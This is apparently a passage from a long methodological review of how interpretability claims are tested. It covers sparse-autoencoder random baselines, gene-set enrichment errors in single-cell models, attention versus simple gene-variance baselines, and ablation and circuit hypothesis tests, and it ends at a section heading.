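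Across two networks, two types of SAE and several baselines, the trained SAEs did better by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The same results could have been reported as showing that trained SAEs significantly outperform random ones. The size of the gaps supports the more sceptical reading, because a researcher who saw the random baseline's sparse probing score of 0.69 would have had little reason to suspect that its directions were random.

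The interpretability gap is also hard to distinguish from noise. Chanin estimates that scores from two single runs of the SAEBench interpretability test must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. That test samples 1,000 features, while Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200. If most of the noise comes from the choice of features, the threshold for 200 features would be about 0.036, which is larger than their gap of 0.03.

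The causal editing test transfers feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to try to make the network place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. One baseline on a Llama model explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Scores this close together and this near 0.5 are weak evidence about either SAE. On Gemma's layer 12, the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is a real success, but the frozen decoder's 0.55 is not much better than doing nothing.

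### How random the baselines are

Both decoder baselines still have trained encoders. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active. The high scores of these baselines therefore show that a feature can have an understandable pattern of activity while pointing in an almost arbitrary direction. The frozen-encoder baseline is a fairer test of random activity patterns, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

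The soft-frozen decoder can also change more than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature is extremely unlikely to lie within the permitted range, but a direction can still get much closer to a true feature than a random direction would be.

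With a tighter limit, a minimum cosine of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the scores for sparse probing and causal editing fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. Most of the performance on these tests therefore does not depend on large changes in direction.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that sparse probing scores are high because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. These matches are real associations rather than sampling luck, because the test measures accuracy on new examples. The search finds them among many random directions in activations that already contain information about the concept.

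### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active in each example. They tested four SAE types in two settings:

| Setting | Explained variance | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | About 0.67 for the three that failed | Almost no features recovered | 99.9% recovered |
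| Some features much more common than others | About 0.71 | 7% to 9% recovered | 43% recovered |

TopK allows a fixed number of active features in each example, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch. The researchers think TopK's stricter limit makes alternative solutions harder to find. On real activations, however, TopK baselines with frozen parts also came close to the fully trained version.

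In the uneven setting, the SAEs recovered mainly the most common features. Under the distribution the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. The rarest features appear about once in 300,000 examples. An SAE can therefore achieve good reconstruction, explaining most of the variation, while missing most of the features, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for rare concepts.

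The setting with equally common features is stronger evidence against using reconstruction to measure correctness. No feature there was more common than the others, so the three SAEs could not have explained two-thirds of the variance by finding only the common ones. The data were simpler than real activations in an important way, because every feature was active independently of the others. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

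### Simple features and misleading averages

A description of a feature in a random network can be correct. For example, "the word 'the'" correctly describes a feature that is active only on "the". Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may faithfully capture the simple processing that a random network does. It would still be a mistake to infer that the network learned the feature or uses it.

The baselines with random decoders need a different interpretation because the underlying network is trained. One of their features was described as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". This description may be accurate about when the feature is active, and the layer may well carry this information. But the score is no evidence that the network uses this feature's direction as a unit.

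Similar averages can also hide good individual features. Suppose 90% of a trained network's features respond to single words and average 0.90, while the other 10% represent abstract ideas and average 0.80 because they are harder to describe. The overall average is 0.89. A random network with only single-word features could score higher, at 0.90, even though only the trained network had learned anything abstract. A sample of 100 features would contain about ten abstract ones, too few to affect the average much.

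This is a good defence of particular features, but it does not make the average score evidence for them. Each abstract feature still needs its own test.

### Features that recur in another SAE

One newer test completely separates trained SAEs from random ones. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five SAEs from different random seeds on the same layer of an image network and paired their features by direction. Li then removed each feature in a pair separately and compared the effects on the network's output. A pair passed if the two effects differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed across three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, but none passed when one SAE had frozen random directions.

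Random directions have almost no chance of passing. Li's formula implies that two features make nearly the same change at the edited layer only if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.87. The best match among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. The test therefore detects arbitrary directions well, which interpretability scores often do not, but beating this baseline is not a demanding standard for a trained SAE.

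A pass is evidence that the feature is more than an accident of one training run. It does not show that the feature's description is right, because two SAEs can find the same direction and a language model can misdescribe it both times. Li tried to check whether matching features kept the same names, but the available image labels covered too few of the features to tell.

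## Gene enrichment of features and attention heads

Some networks are trained on genes, proteins or DNA instead of text. Geneformer and scGPT, for example, were each trained on about 30 million human cells, with the active genes in a cell as tokens. An SAE feature in such a network is active on genes, but a list of 20 gene names means little to most readers. Researchers therefore compare the list with databases of gene sets, such as the genes known to take part in cell division. If the overlap is larger than chance would explain, they name the feature after the set.

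This is called enrichment analysis. Biologists have long used it, and about 10,000 articles a year now mention it, according to *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026). Its errors are therefore better documented than those of most interpretability metrics.

### Fisher's exact test

Suppose 3 of a feature's 20 top genes belong to a particular gene set. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an overlap at least this large if someone had picked the 20 genes at random from a background list. For a background of N genes, of which K are in the set, the probability that exactly k of n random genes are in the set is

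C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities for the observed overlap and every larger one. It depends heavily on the background:

| Background | Background genes in the set | Expected overlap | Observed overlap | Enrichment | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 genes, roughly the whole genome | 100 | 0.1 | 3 | 30-fold | 0.00013 |
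| The 2,000 genes that could have appeared | 60 | 0.6 | 3 | 5-fold | 0.020 |

A gene that is inactive in every cell of the sample never reaches the network, so it can't be one of a feature's top genes. In this example, the cells use 10% of all genes but 60% of the genes in the set, so almost any list of genes from these cells would look enriched against the whole genome. Using the right background makes the p-value about 150 times as large, although the feature and the overlap stay the same.

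A strong enrichment can persist when the background changes. If 10 of the 20 genes were in the set, the p-value would be below one in a billion with either background. *A gene set collection of human RBP target genes* reports a real example, an analysis of the genes targeted by the protein PUM2. PUM2's own gene set ranked first with all three backgrounds the researchers tried.

### Error rates in genomics

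Bora and colleagues used data from leukaemia cells to test how the choice of background genes affects enrichment results. With only the detected genes as background, 207 pathways were significant. With all annotated genes, another 601 pathways were significant, so about three-quarters of the longer list were probably false positives. An earlier analysis of seven datasets by the same group had suggested a false positive rate of 60% to 80%, though Bora and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how severe the problem is.

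Few papers give readers enough information to check. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, found an appropriate background in only 8 of 197 analyses of this type. They warn that the problem is worse for single-cell data, where researchers detect only a few thousand genes. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, point out that some software also drops genes without annotations from the background or undercounts the tests. Ziemann worked on all three of these papers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

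Fisher's test also treats each gene as a separate draw, but genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, so if one makes the list, others are likely to as well. For a set of m genes with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the test statistic rises in proportion to (m − 1)ρ, the same expression as in the design effect for clustered tokens.

In *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010) repeatedly shuffled the samples' group labels in 202 real datasets, so that any enriched gene set was a false positive. With a Bonferroni correction, at most 5% of the shuffles should have produced a false positive, but the rate was often above 50%, and in some datasets above 80%.

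*A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods* reports a lower figure for the same kind of test, with 2.5% of gene sets passing a 1% threshold under shuffled labels. The two results are compatible because Gatti and colleagues counted analyses with at least one false result, while the 2.5% is the share of all tests that gave a false result. In a database of 1,000 sets, that would still be 25 false results before any correction.

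Two other biases come from the databases:

- Gene sets overlap, so one coincidence can count several times. With 1,000 sets and a Benjamini-Hochberg target of 5%, a single p-value of 0.00013 would not pass, because the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00005. If three overlapping sets contained the same three genes and all had that p-value, all three would pass, because the cut-off for the third is 0.00015.
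- Some genes and sets have far more annotations than others. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* found one gene, TGFB1, in over 1,000 sets and another in only two. Fisher's test also overstates the significance of sets with many annotated genes, according to *GeneWalk identifies relevant gene functions for a biological context*.

### Random genes or random features

Fisher's test uses a random-gene null, which compares the feature's gene list with equally long lists of random genes. These random lists don't preserve the correlations between the feature's genes. The alternative is to keep the genes and randomise whatever selected them.

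*Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment* (Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito, 2021) compared the two approaches on maps of the brain. Neuroscientists look for genes whose activity varies across the brain in the same way as some other measurement, such as cortical thickness, and then test those genes for enrichment. Fulcher and colleagues replaced the measurement with random numbers 10,000 times.

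When Fulcher and colleagues also scrambled each gene's data, so that genes were no longer correlated, the average gene category was significant for 0.002% of the random maps. With real gene data, the average was 1.5% in mice and 1.0% in humans, over 500 times as high. Some categories were significant for more than 20% of the maps, including "regulation of synaptic plasticity" in mice. These categories sound like plausible findings about the brain. Published studies reported categories with high false positive rates more often than other categories. They recommend calculating p-values from random maps instead of random genes.

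The SAE equivalent of a random map is a random feature. Geneformer learned which genes tend to be active together, so related genes probably have similar activations, and even an arbitrary direction might pick out a group of them. That direction's label would correctly describe the genes, but it would not be evidence that the SAE had found a meaningful unit.

### An atlas of 82,525 features

The largest application of enrichment to SAE features in single-cell models so far is Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026). Kendiukhov trained an SAE on each layer of Geneformer and scGPT. The Geneformer activations came from 2,000 cells of K562, a human leukaemia cell line.

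For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested them against five databases, with a target false discovery rate of 5%. Of Geneformer's 82,525 features, 43,241 (52.4%) had at least one significant enrichment. These features had 336,067 enrichments in total, about eight each. Because the databases overlap, many of the enrichments probably come from the same few genes counted under several names. In scGPT, 31.0% of 24,527 features had at least one significant enrichment.

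Kendiukhov does not state which background set of genes was used for Fisher's test. The K562 cells had an average of 2,028 active genes each, but the active genes differ between cells, so more than 2,028 could have appeared across all the cells. If the background was the whole genome, some of the labels are false, but the published figures are not enough to work out how many.

The study also didn't compare its labels against a null from random genes or a random network, so it is hard to know what share of features would get a label by chance. Its only permutation test was for which features tend to be active together. If Kendiukhov corrected for multiple tests separately for each feature and each of the five databases, a feature with no real enrichment could have up to a 23% chance of getting at least one label (1 − 0.95⁵), even with the right background and independent genes.

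One useful baseline would be to run the same procedure on lists of 20 random genes with activity levels matched to the real lists. Another would be to train SAEs on a Geneformer with random weights. Geneformer receives each cell's genes in order of their relative activity, so a feature in a random network might respond to a position in that order. If the genes that usually appear near that position share a function, the feature would get a label.

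There are still good reasons to think that many of the labels reflect real biology. The top genes of one feature include MKI67, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB, all well known for their roles in cell division. The procedure also left many features unlabeled. It labeled only 14.3% of the 189 features that closely matched one of a layer's 50 main directions of variation, compared with 52.5% of the others. A missing label is weak evidence that a feature has no meaning, because a list of 20 genes gives the test little power. Bora and colleagues found that 700 to 900 genes worked best in a typical experiment comparing gene activity.

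Some of the atlas's other high percentages are less informative. At layer 11 of Geneformer, 98.5% of unlabelled features belonged to a group that included labelled features. But the groups covered 99.3% of all features in that layer, so almost any feature would have qualified. Kendiukhov acknowledges that membership may be nearly unavoidable.

### Checks on the labels

Kendiukhov ran two experiments that test more than overlap:

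| Result | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Features with at least one label | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Median specificity when one feature is removed | 2.36 | 0.98 |
| Transcription factors with a target-specific response | 3 of 48 | Not tested |

In the first experiment, Kendiukhov removed one feature at a time and measured how much the network's output changed for each gene. Specificity is the average change for genes in the feature's labelled set divided by the average change for all other genes. A value of 1 means the feature affects both groups equally. In Geneformer, 30 of the 50 features tested had a specificity above 2, and one reached 114.5.

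These results are better evidence than the labels alone, but the test is fairly easy to pass. A feature is inactive on most genes, and the only direct effect of removing it is on the activations of genes where it was active. The same genes determined its label, so some specificity is almost guaranteed. Kendiukhov also chose the 50 features because they had many annotations, so the median may not apply to the other labelled features. Swapping labels between features and recalculating the specificity would show how much of it depends on the right label.

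In scGPT, none of the 50 features had a specificity above 2. Kendiukhov cautions that this experiment probably understates the true figure, because the original gene activity levels were no longer available and the experiment had to use a value of 1.0 for every gene. The result is therefore inconclusive, and scGPT's 7,595 labelled features have no support yet from this kind of test.

The second experiment tested whether Geneformer had learned which genes a transcription factor regulates. A transcription factor is a protein that turns other genes up or down. Kendiukhov used data from CRISPRi, a technique that suppresses a chosen gene, to see which Geneformer features changed when a transcription factor was suppressed. If the network had learned what the factor regulates, the features that changed should be enriched for the factor's known targets.

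Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases, but the response matched the known targets for only 3 of 48 transcription factors. If each factor had a 5% chance of matching by luck, two or three would match. With SAEs trained on cells from several tissues, five matched at the same layer, but none of the original three was among them, which also looks more like chance than a consistent signal.

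Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself, which has learned which genes are active together but little about which genes control which. This is plausible, but the test could have missed real knowledge of regulation. It used only 20 cells for each suppressed gene, and an average of only 2.5 features responded. It also took its known targets from TRRUST, a database that Kendiukhov notes contains only a fraction of the true relationships.

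Two follow-up studies looked at connections between features. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed well-annotated features and recorded which later features changed. Among pairs in which both features had labels, 52.9% shared at least one. Kendiukhov describes this as far above chance because there are thousands of possible labels. But some of these features have more than 100 labels each, so unrelated pairs could often share one too. A fairer baseline would pair each removed feature with random later features. The circuits also predicted the direction of changes in gene activity in CRISPRi data correctly only 56.4% of the time.

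In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed each of 4,065 features in one Geneformer layer. Eight of the 20 features with the most connections had no label. Kendiukhov calls this striking, but 46% of all the features had no label, so about nine of the 20 would be expected to lack one by chance. The data support the more modest conclusion that whether a feature has a label does little to predict how many later features depend on it.

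### Attention heads and a simple baseline

Researchers have also tried to infer gene regulation from attention, treating a head's strong attention from one gene to another as a sign that one may regulate the other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested whether such links predict what happens when a gene is suppressed.

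For each suppressed gene in K562 cells, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by the strength of their link to it. The AUROC is the probability that a gene whose activity changed ranks above one whose activity did not.

| Basis for ranking the genes | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention, layer 13 | 0.704 |
| Correlation with the suppressed gene | 0.703 |
| Variance of each gene's activity | 0.881 |
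| Variance, average activity and detection rate combined | 0.895 |

Attention's score is roughly 23 standard errors above the 0.5 that guessing would give. Taken alone, it would look like strong evidence that attention had captured regulation. But ranking genes by their variance works much better, and it uses neither the network nor the identity of the suppressed gene. Genes that vary a lot are simply more likely to change whatever the researcher suppresses. (The variance figure comes from 151 suppressed genes and the others in the table from 280, but the gap is far too large for this to explain.)

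Geneticists have seen a similar problem. *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis* reports that the number of annotations a gene has is enough to predict whether it is linked to a disease. A method that finds disease genes may therefore be finding only well-studied genes.

Attention could still contain information that the simple measures lack, so Kendiukhov added it to a model that already used them. Across 559,720 gene pairs, adding attention changed the AUROC by −0.0004 (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.000). Kendiukhov cites the number of pairs as proof that the test could have detected a small improvement, but pairs that share a suppressed gene are not independent, and there were only 280 such genes. The narrow confidence interval is more convincing evidence, because Kendiukhov calculated it by resampling whole suppression experiments.

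### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov next ranked all 324 of Geneformer's attention heads by how well they matched the known relationships in TRRUST, and removed some of them:

| Heads removed | AUROC afterwards | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | |
| Top 5 | 0.704 | 0.24 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 | 0.10 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | below 10⁻⁸ |

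Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. The p-values make the difference look large, but removing the random heads lowered the AUROC by only 0.007, compared with 0.003 for the top 50 "regulatory" heads. Neither change would matter much to someone using the predictions.

The difference may also come from where the heads are. The baseline of 0.704 matches the score for attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov measured the other scores at that layer too, removing heads from later layers could not have changed them, because information flows only forward through the network. Measuring at layer 13 would also explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the AUROC at exactly the baseline. The match with TRRUST was strongest in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads were probably there, while random heads would come from all layers. Kendiukhov did check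 that removing the top-ranked heads disturbed the network, and it changed the final output 23 times as much as removing random heads did. But a larger change would be expected if the top-ranked heads were close to the output, and it doesn't show that they could affect layer 13.

The comparison with variance does not depend on this experiment, so it remains the stronger evidence against reading regulation from attention.

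### Where attention does better

In RPE1, a retinal cell line, attention had an AUROC of 0.748 at layer 15 across 1,251 suppressed genes, compared with 0.658 for correlation (p < 10⁻¹⁰). A researcher studying only these cells could reasonably have reported that attention captures regulation that correlation does not.

But variance alone scored 0.866 in RPE1 cells, and the three simple measures together scored 0.942. Adding attention raised this by 0.0001. The confidence interval excluded zero (0.0001 to 0.0001 after rounding), so the improvement was statistically significant but far too small to be useful. Kendiukhov's explanation is that attention reflects the simple properties of genes better than correlation does. In another K562 dataset, where researchers had activated genes instead of suppressing them, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

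Attention links in Geneformer's early layers matched known protein interactions better than chance (AUROC 0.64 at the first layer), while links in later layers matched known gene regulation (0.75 at layer 15). It is less clear how much of the match with gene regulation goes beyond simple properties of genes. Kendiukhov reports that about 76% of attention's advantage over chance disappeared after adjusting for gene activity in one analysis, but that 97% remained in another.

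Kendiukhov also points out that the study has no decisive positive control, a method known to recover true regulation that could confirm the tests would detect it. The genes that change after a suppression are also not all direct targets, since one affected gene can affect others. A head that correctly identified direct targets could therefore score poorly.

### More cells, better and worse

Kendiukhov also tested whether attention in scGPT matched TRRUST better when it was calculated from more kidney cells. The answer depended on the metric.

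For one metric, Kendiukhov kept the 100 strongest links for each gene and calculated the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected links that are in TRRUST) and recall (the share of TRRUST's links that are selected):

F1 = 2 × correct links / (selected links + links in TRRUST)

F1 fell in all nine runs when the number of cells increased from 200 to 1,000 (p = 0.002). The average AUROC, which uses the complete ranking, rose from 0.858 with 200 cells to 0.925 with 1,000 and 0.934 with 3,000.

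The p-value for the fall in F1 is the chance that nine coin tosses all land tails, 1/2⁹, so it does not depend on the size of the fall. The selection included about 193,000 links among 1,930 genes, but TRRUST had only 51 links among those genes. Even if the selection had included all 51, F1 would have been only about 0.0005. The actual scores were around 0.0001, or about ten correct links. The fall was consistent, but it came from gaining or losing a few links.

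F1 is more relevant to a biologist who plans to test only the strongest links, and AUROC to someone comparing the overall ranking. A researcher who reported only one could have concluded, with a small p-value, that more data helps or that it hurts, depending on the metric. Kendiukhov recommends reporting both.

### Protein and DNA models

Studies of protein models have more often included a baseline. These models treat the amino acids in a protein as tokens, and the Swiss-Prot database records which parts of many proteins have known functions. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small protein model, ESM-2, and compared each feature with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. They counted a feature as a match if its F1 score for some concept was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. Unlike a p-value, F1 does not improve automatically with more data.

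Up to 2,548 of the 10,420 SAE features per layer (24%) matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the network's own 320 neurons per layer (14%). The raw counts exaggerate the difference because each SAE had many more features than the layer had neurons. The number of distinct concepts matched is a better comparison. The features covered 143 concepts and the neurons covered 15, although a larger dictionary has more chances to match each concept.

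Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a version of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of the resulting features matched a biological concept in Swiss-Prot, but hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. A random network can pass on the identity of a token, much as random language models do with words, but recognising a binding site requires information about the surrounding amino acids. Matches to Swiss-Prot concepts are therefore good evidence that ESM-2 learned something about proteins.

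The baseline doesn't guarantee that each label is right. Simon and Zou measured recall by counting a region as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it. One feature was active at only two positions in each of the 45 examples of one type of region. Its recall was 0.011 when they counted amino acids and 1.0 when they counted regions. This method can give high recall to a feature that detects a small part of a region, but the label then describes the whole region. In another case, three features received the same label for a barrel-shaped structure in one family of proteins. Only one was specific to that family (F1 = 0.998). The other two also responded to similar structures elsewhere, but still passed easily with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611.

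Features match more concepts in larger models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found matches for 48.9% of 476 concepts in a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters, compared with 15% to 20% in the version with 8 million. These figures are the share of concepts that have a matching feature, so they aren't comparable with the share of Geneformer features that have a label.

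*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) used F1 to compare HyenaDNA features with sites where transcription factors attach to DNA. These sites are short sequence patterns, so a random network might preserve some of the information needed to recognise them, as it did with amino acids. A comparison with shuffled weights would therefore be especially useful. *GENOME-FACTORY* (2026), a software library for DNA models, uses regression to link SAE features to measurements such as sequence length. Its developers describe this as an initial step, not a fully validated tool for biological discovery.

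*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts how proteins fold, randomises the SAE instead of the network. Its researchers could label 13.7% of the features in a trained dictionary and 1.1% in an untrained one. The gap is good evidence that training the SAE helped, but it does not show how much the network had learned, because both dictionaries were applied to the same kind of activations. The researchers regard the labels as descriptions, not causal tests, because they had not yet removed or added any feature to see whether the model's output changed.

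## Testing explanations by intervention

Enrichment scores and probe accuracies measure what a network's activations are associated with. To test a causal claim, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether the output responds as the explanation predicts. Elazar and colleagues did this by removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT, and Kendiukhov did it by removing 50 well-annotated features from Geneformer. But neither experiment shows how often an explanation with a high score also passes an independent test.

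### How often ablation supports an enriched feature

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures this for SAE features in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The researchers trained an SAE on each of two layers per model and then did the following:

1. On a second part of the text, they found the token that became most common, relative to its usual frequency, immediately after the feature was active. This token was the feature's "concept", and the ratio was its enrichment.
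2. They kept features with an enrichment above 4 and took the 150 highest in each of the four settings.
3. On a third part of the text, they subtracted each feature's contribution and measured how much worse the network became at predicting the concept token (ΔL_concept) and all other tokens (ΔL_other).
4. They counted the feature as supported if removing it hurt prediction of the concept and the following score was above 1.96:

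S = (ΔL_concept − ΔL_other) / standard error of the difference

5. They repeated the test with three control features from the same layer, which were about equally active but had different concepts.

They had also checked that the enrichment threshold rejected meaningless features. In each of the four settings, they scored a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that was almost never active. None of these 16 features passed the threshold.

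The table gives the results. Its last two columns concern positive controls, which are directions that should pass the test if it works.

| Setting | Features tested | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
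| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |
| All four | 405 | 45% | 0.5% | | |

Enrichment therefore carries information about what a feature does. If it only picked out active features, the matched controls would have passed as often. But more than half of the enriched features failed, so a high enrichment score is not enough to show that the network uses the feature as its label suggests. The pass rate was slightly higher, at 55%, among the ten most enriched features in each setting.

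The 95% confidence interval for the 45% figure is 29% to 58%. It would be about 40% to 50% if the 405 features were independent, but many share a concept and tend to pass or fail together, so the results are about as informative as those from 45 independent features.

### How far to trust the ablation test

The criterion for support is itself a significance test, so it depends on the amount of text. If removing a feature has a small but real effect and gives S = 1, four times as much text would be expected to give S = 2, and the feature would pass. The 45% is the share of features whose effects were detectable in this sample, and a larger sample would probably raise it. More text would not help features with no specific effect, which should pass about 2.5% of the time by chance. The first control for each feature passed 2% of the time. (The 0.5% in the table is lower because most of a feature's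 three controls had to pass.)

Of the original 600 features, four could not be tested because they had no suitable control, and 191 because their concepts were too rare in the third part of the text. For 118 of the 191, the concept was "send", the end of the surname "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the second part, all in one article, and never in the third. These 118 features had passed the enrichment threshold because of that single article. If all 191 counted as unsupported, the overall share of supported features would fall to 31%.

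For the positive controls, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that most increases the network's score for the concept token. Removing it should hurt prediction of that token more than prediction of other tokens. This worked in Pythia-160M, where the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the enriched features. In Pythia-410M, removing the direction often had the wrong effect, so the controls could not show whether the test works in that model. They also don't show that it fails, since at layer 8 the test supported far more enriched features than positive controls.

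If the test detected real features in Pythia-160M as reliably as it detected positive controls, their true share would be about 44% (0.40 / 0.90). But the researchers calculated the control directions from the same text they used for the test and chose them for their strong influence on the concept, so the test probably misses more of the weaker effects that ordinary features have.

Researchers can also test a feature by activating it instead of removing it. When the researchers activated features where they are normally inactive, 65% helped the network predict the concept, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation (removal) test. In total, 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The researchers did not run matched controls for activation, so it is unclear how many unrelated features would have passed.

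The method rejected all 16 meaningless features, but the researchers say that this set of null features tests little. The noisy copies were easy to reject because they scored between 1.0 and 1.2, while the features they came from scored between 137 and 187. In an earlier version, which defined a feature's concept as the token on which it was active instead of the next token, one noisy copy passed with an enrichment of 69.

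They made this change and several others after seeing the results of a first run, which is a forking path. However, the first run's results were similar, with support for 46% of enriched features and 7% of controls. They had also committed beforehand to withdrawing the claim if the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests for circuits instead of single features. They started from three properties that an ideal circuit should have:

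- Equivalence means that the circuit does the task as well as the full network. The null hypothesis is that each outperforms the other on about half of the inputs, within 10 percentage points.
- Independence means that nothing relevant remains once the circuit is gone. The null hypothesis is that the scores of the rest of the network are statistically independent of the full network's scores.
- Minimality means that every connection is needed. The researchers add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of its connections, which presumably does nothing useful. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. The null hypothesis for a real connection is that removing it matters more than at least 90% of these random removals.

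In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so the circuit passes if the researcher fails to reject it. The researchers applied the tests to four published circuits and to two networks compiled from simple programs, whose true circuits are known.

| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the full network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | None, because they always tie | Pass | Pass | Pass |
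| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the recipient of an object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a later year | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the main text says that the circuit passed, while the appendix says that it failed and that fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones.

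The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse but not by how much, so a circuit that was slightly worse on every input would fail completely. A circuit can pass the independence test because there is too little data to detect a problem. The induction data consisted of only 40 sequences, and the measured dependence (0.001) was no smaller than for the circuits that failed (0.000 to 0.001), although this measure may not be comparable between tasks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

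Two more lenient tests compare the published circuit with 100 random ones. To show at the 5% significance level that it is better than 90% of random circuits, the published circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The circuits for names and years matched the full network more closely than random circuits containing 90% of its connections, and the other two matched it more closely than random circuits containing 30%. So all four circuits are far from arbitrary, though none is ideal.

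The researchers then tested whether removing the published circuit did more damage than removing a random one of the same size. It did in all four cases when the random circuits came from the rest of the network. But for names and years, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the entire network when the researchers substituted activations from an altered prompt. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zero. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

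A circuit can also matter to a task without being specific to it. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components such as whole layers are consistent across inputs, but circuits for unrelated tasks consist largely of the same components. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their tasks but vary across inputs.

### Real effects with the wrong explanation

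An ablation can have a large effect because it puts the network in a state that never normally occurs. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model chose between two possible capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. A researcher could easily have concluded that the selected neurons store facts about capitals.

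Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions. If the neurons had carried the answer, this should have disrupted the model's preference, but the preference hardly changed. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and differed between questions by only about 0.12. The network depended on this nearly constant signal, and zeroing the neurons removed it. Zeroing is less of a problem for SAE features, which are normally zero on most tokens.

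An average can also mislead by hiding prompts on which a component has the opposite effect. Suppose that removing a component lowers the network's preference for the right answer by 2 units on 70% of prompts and raises it by 1 unit on the other 30%. The average effect is a fall of 1.1 units. With 1,000 prompts, that is about 25 standard errors from zero, yet the claim that the component helps the network is wrong for 300 of them.

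*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, gives two real cases. In the first, an SAE feature seemed important for naming the recipient of an object, but it was involved only when the prompt mentioned the giver first. In the second, researchers added a vector to a model's activations to steer its answers on gun rights. The average response rose smoothly with the strength of the vector, but a sizable fraction of examples moved in the opposite direction.

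The post recommends reporting the variance between inputs along with the average. This would show that something is wrong, but not which inputs are different. The post also warns that searching through possible subgroups for an explanation starts to look like p-hacking. A researcher could use one set of prompts to find the subgroup and another to test it.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

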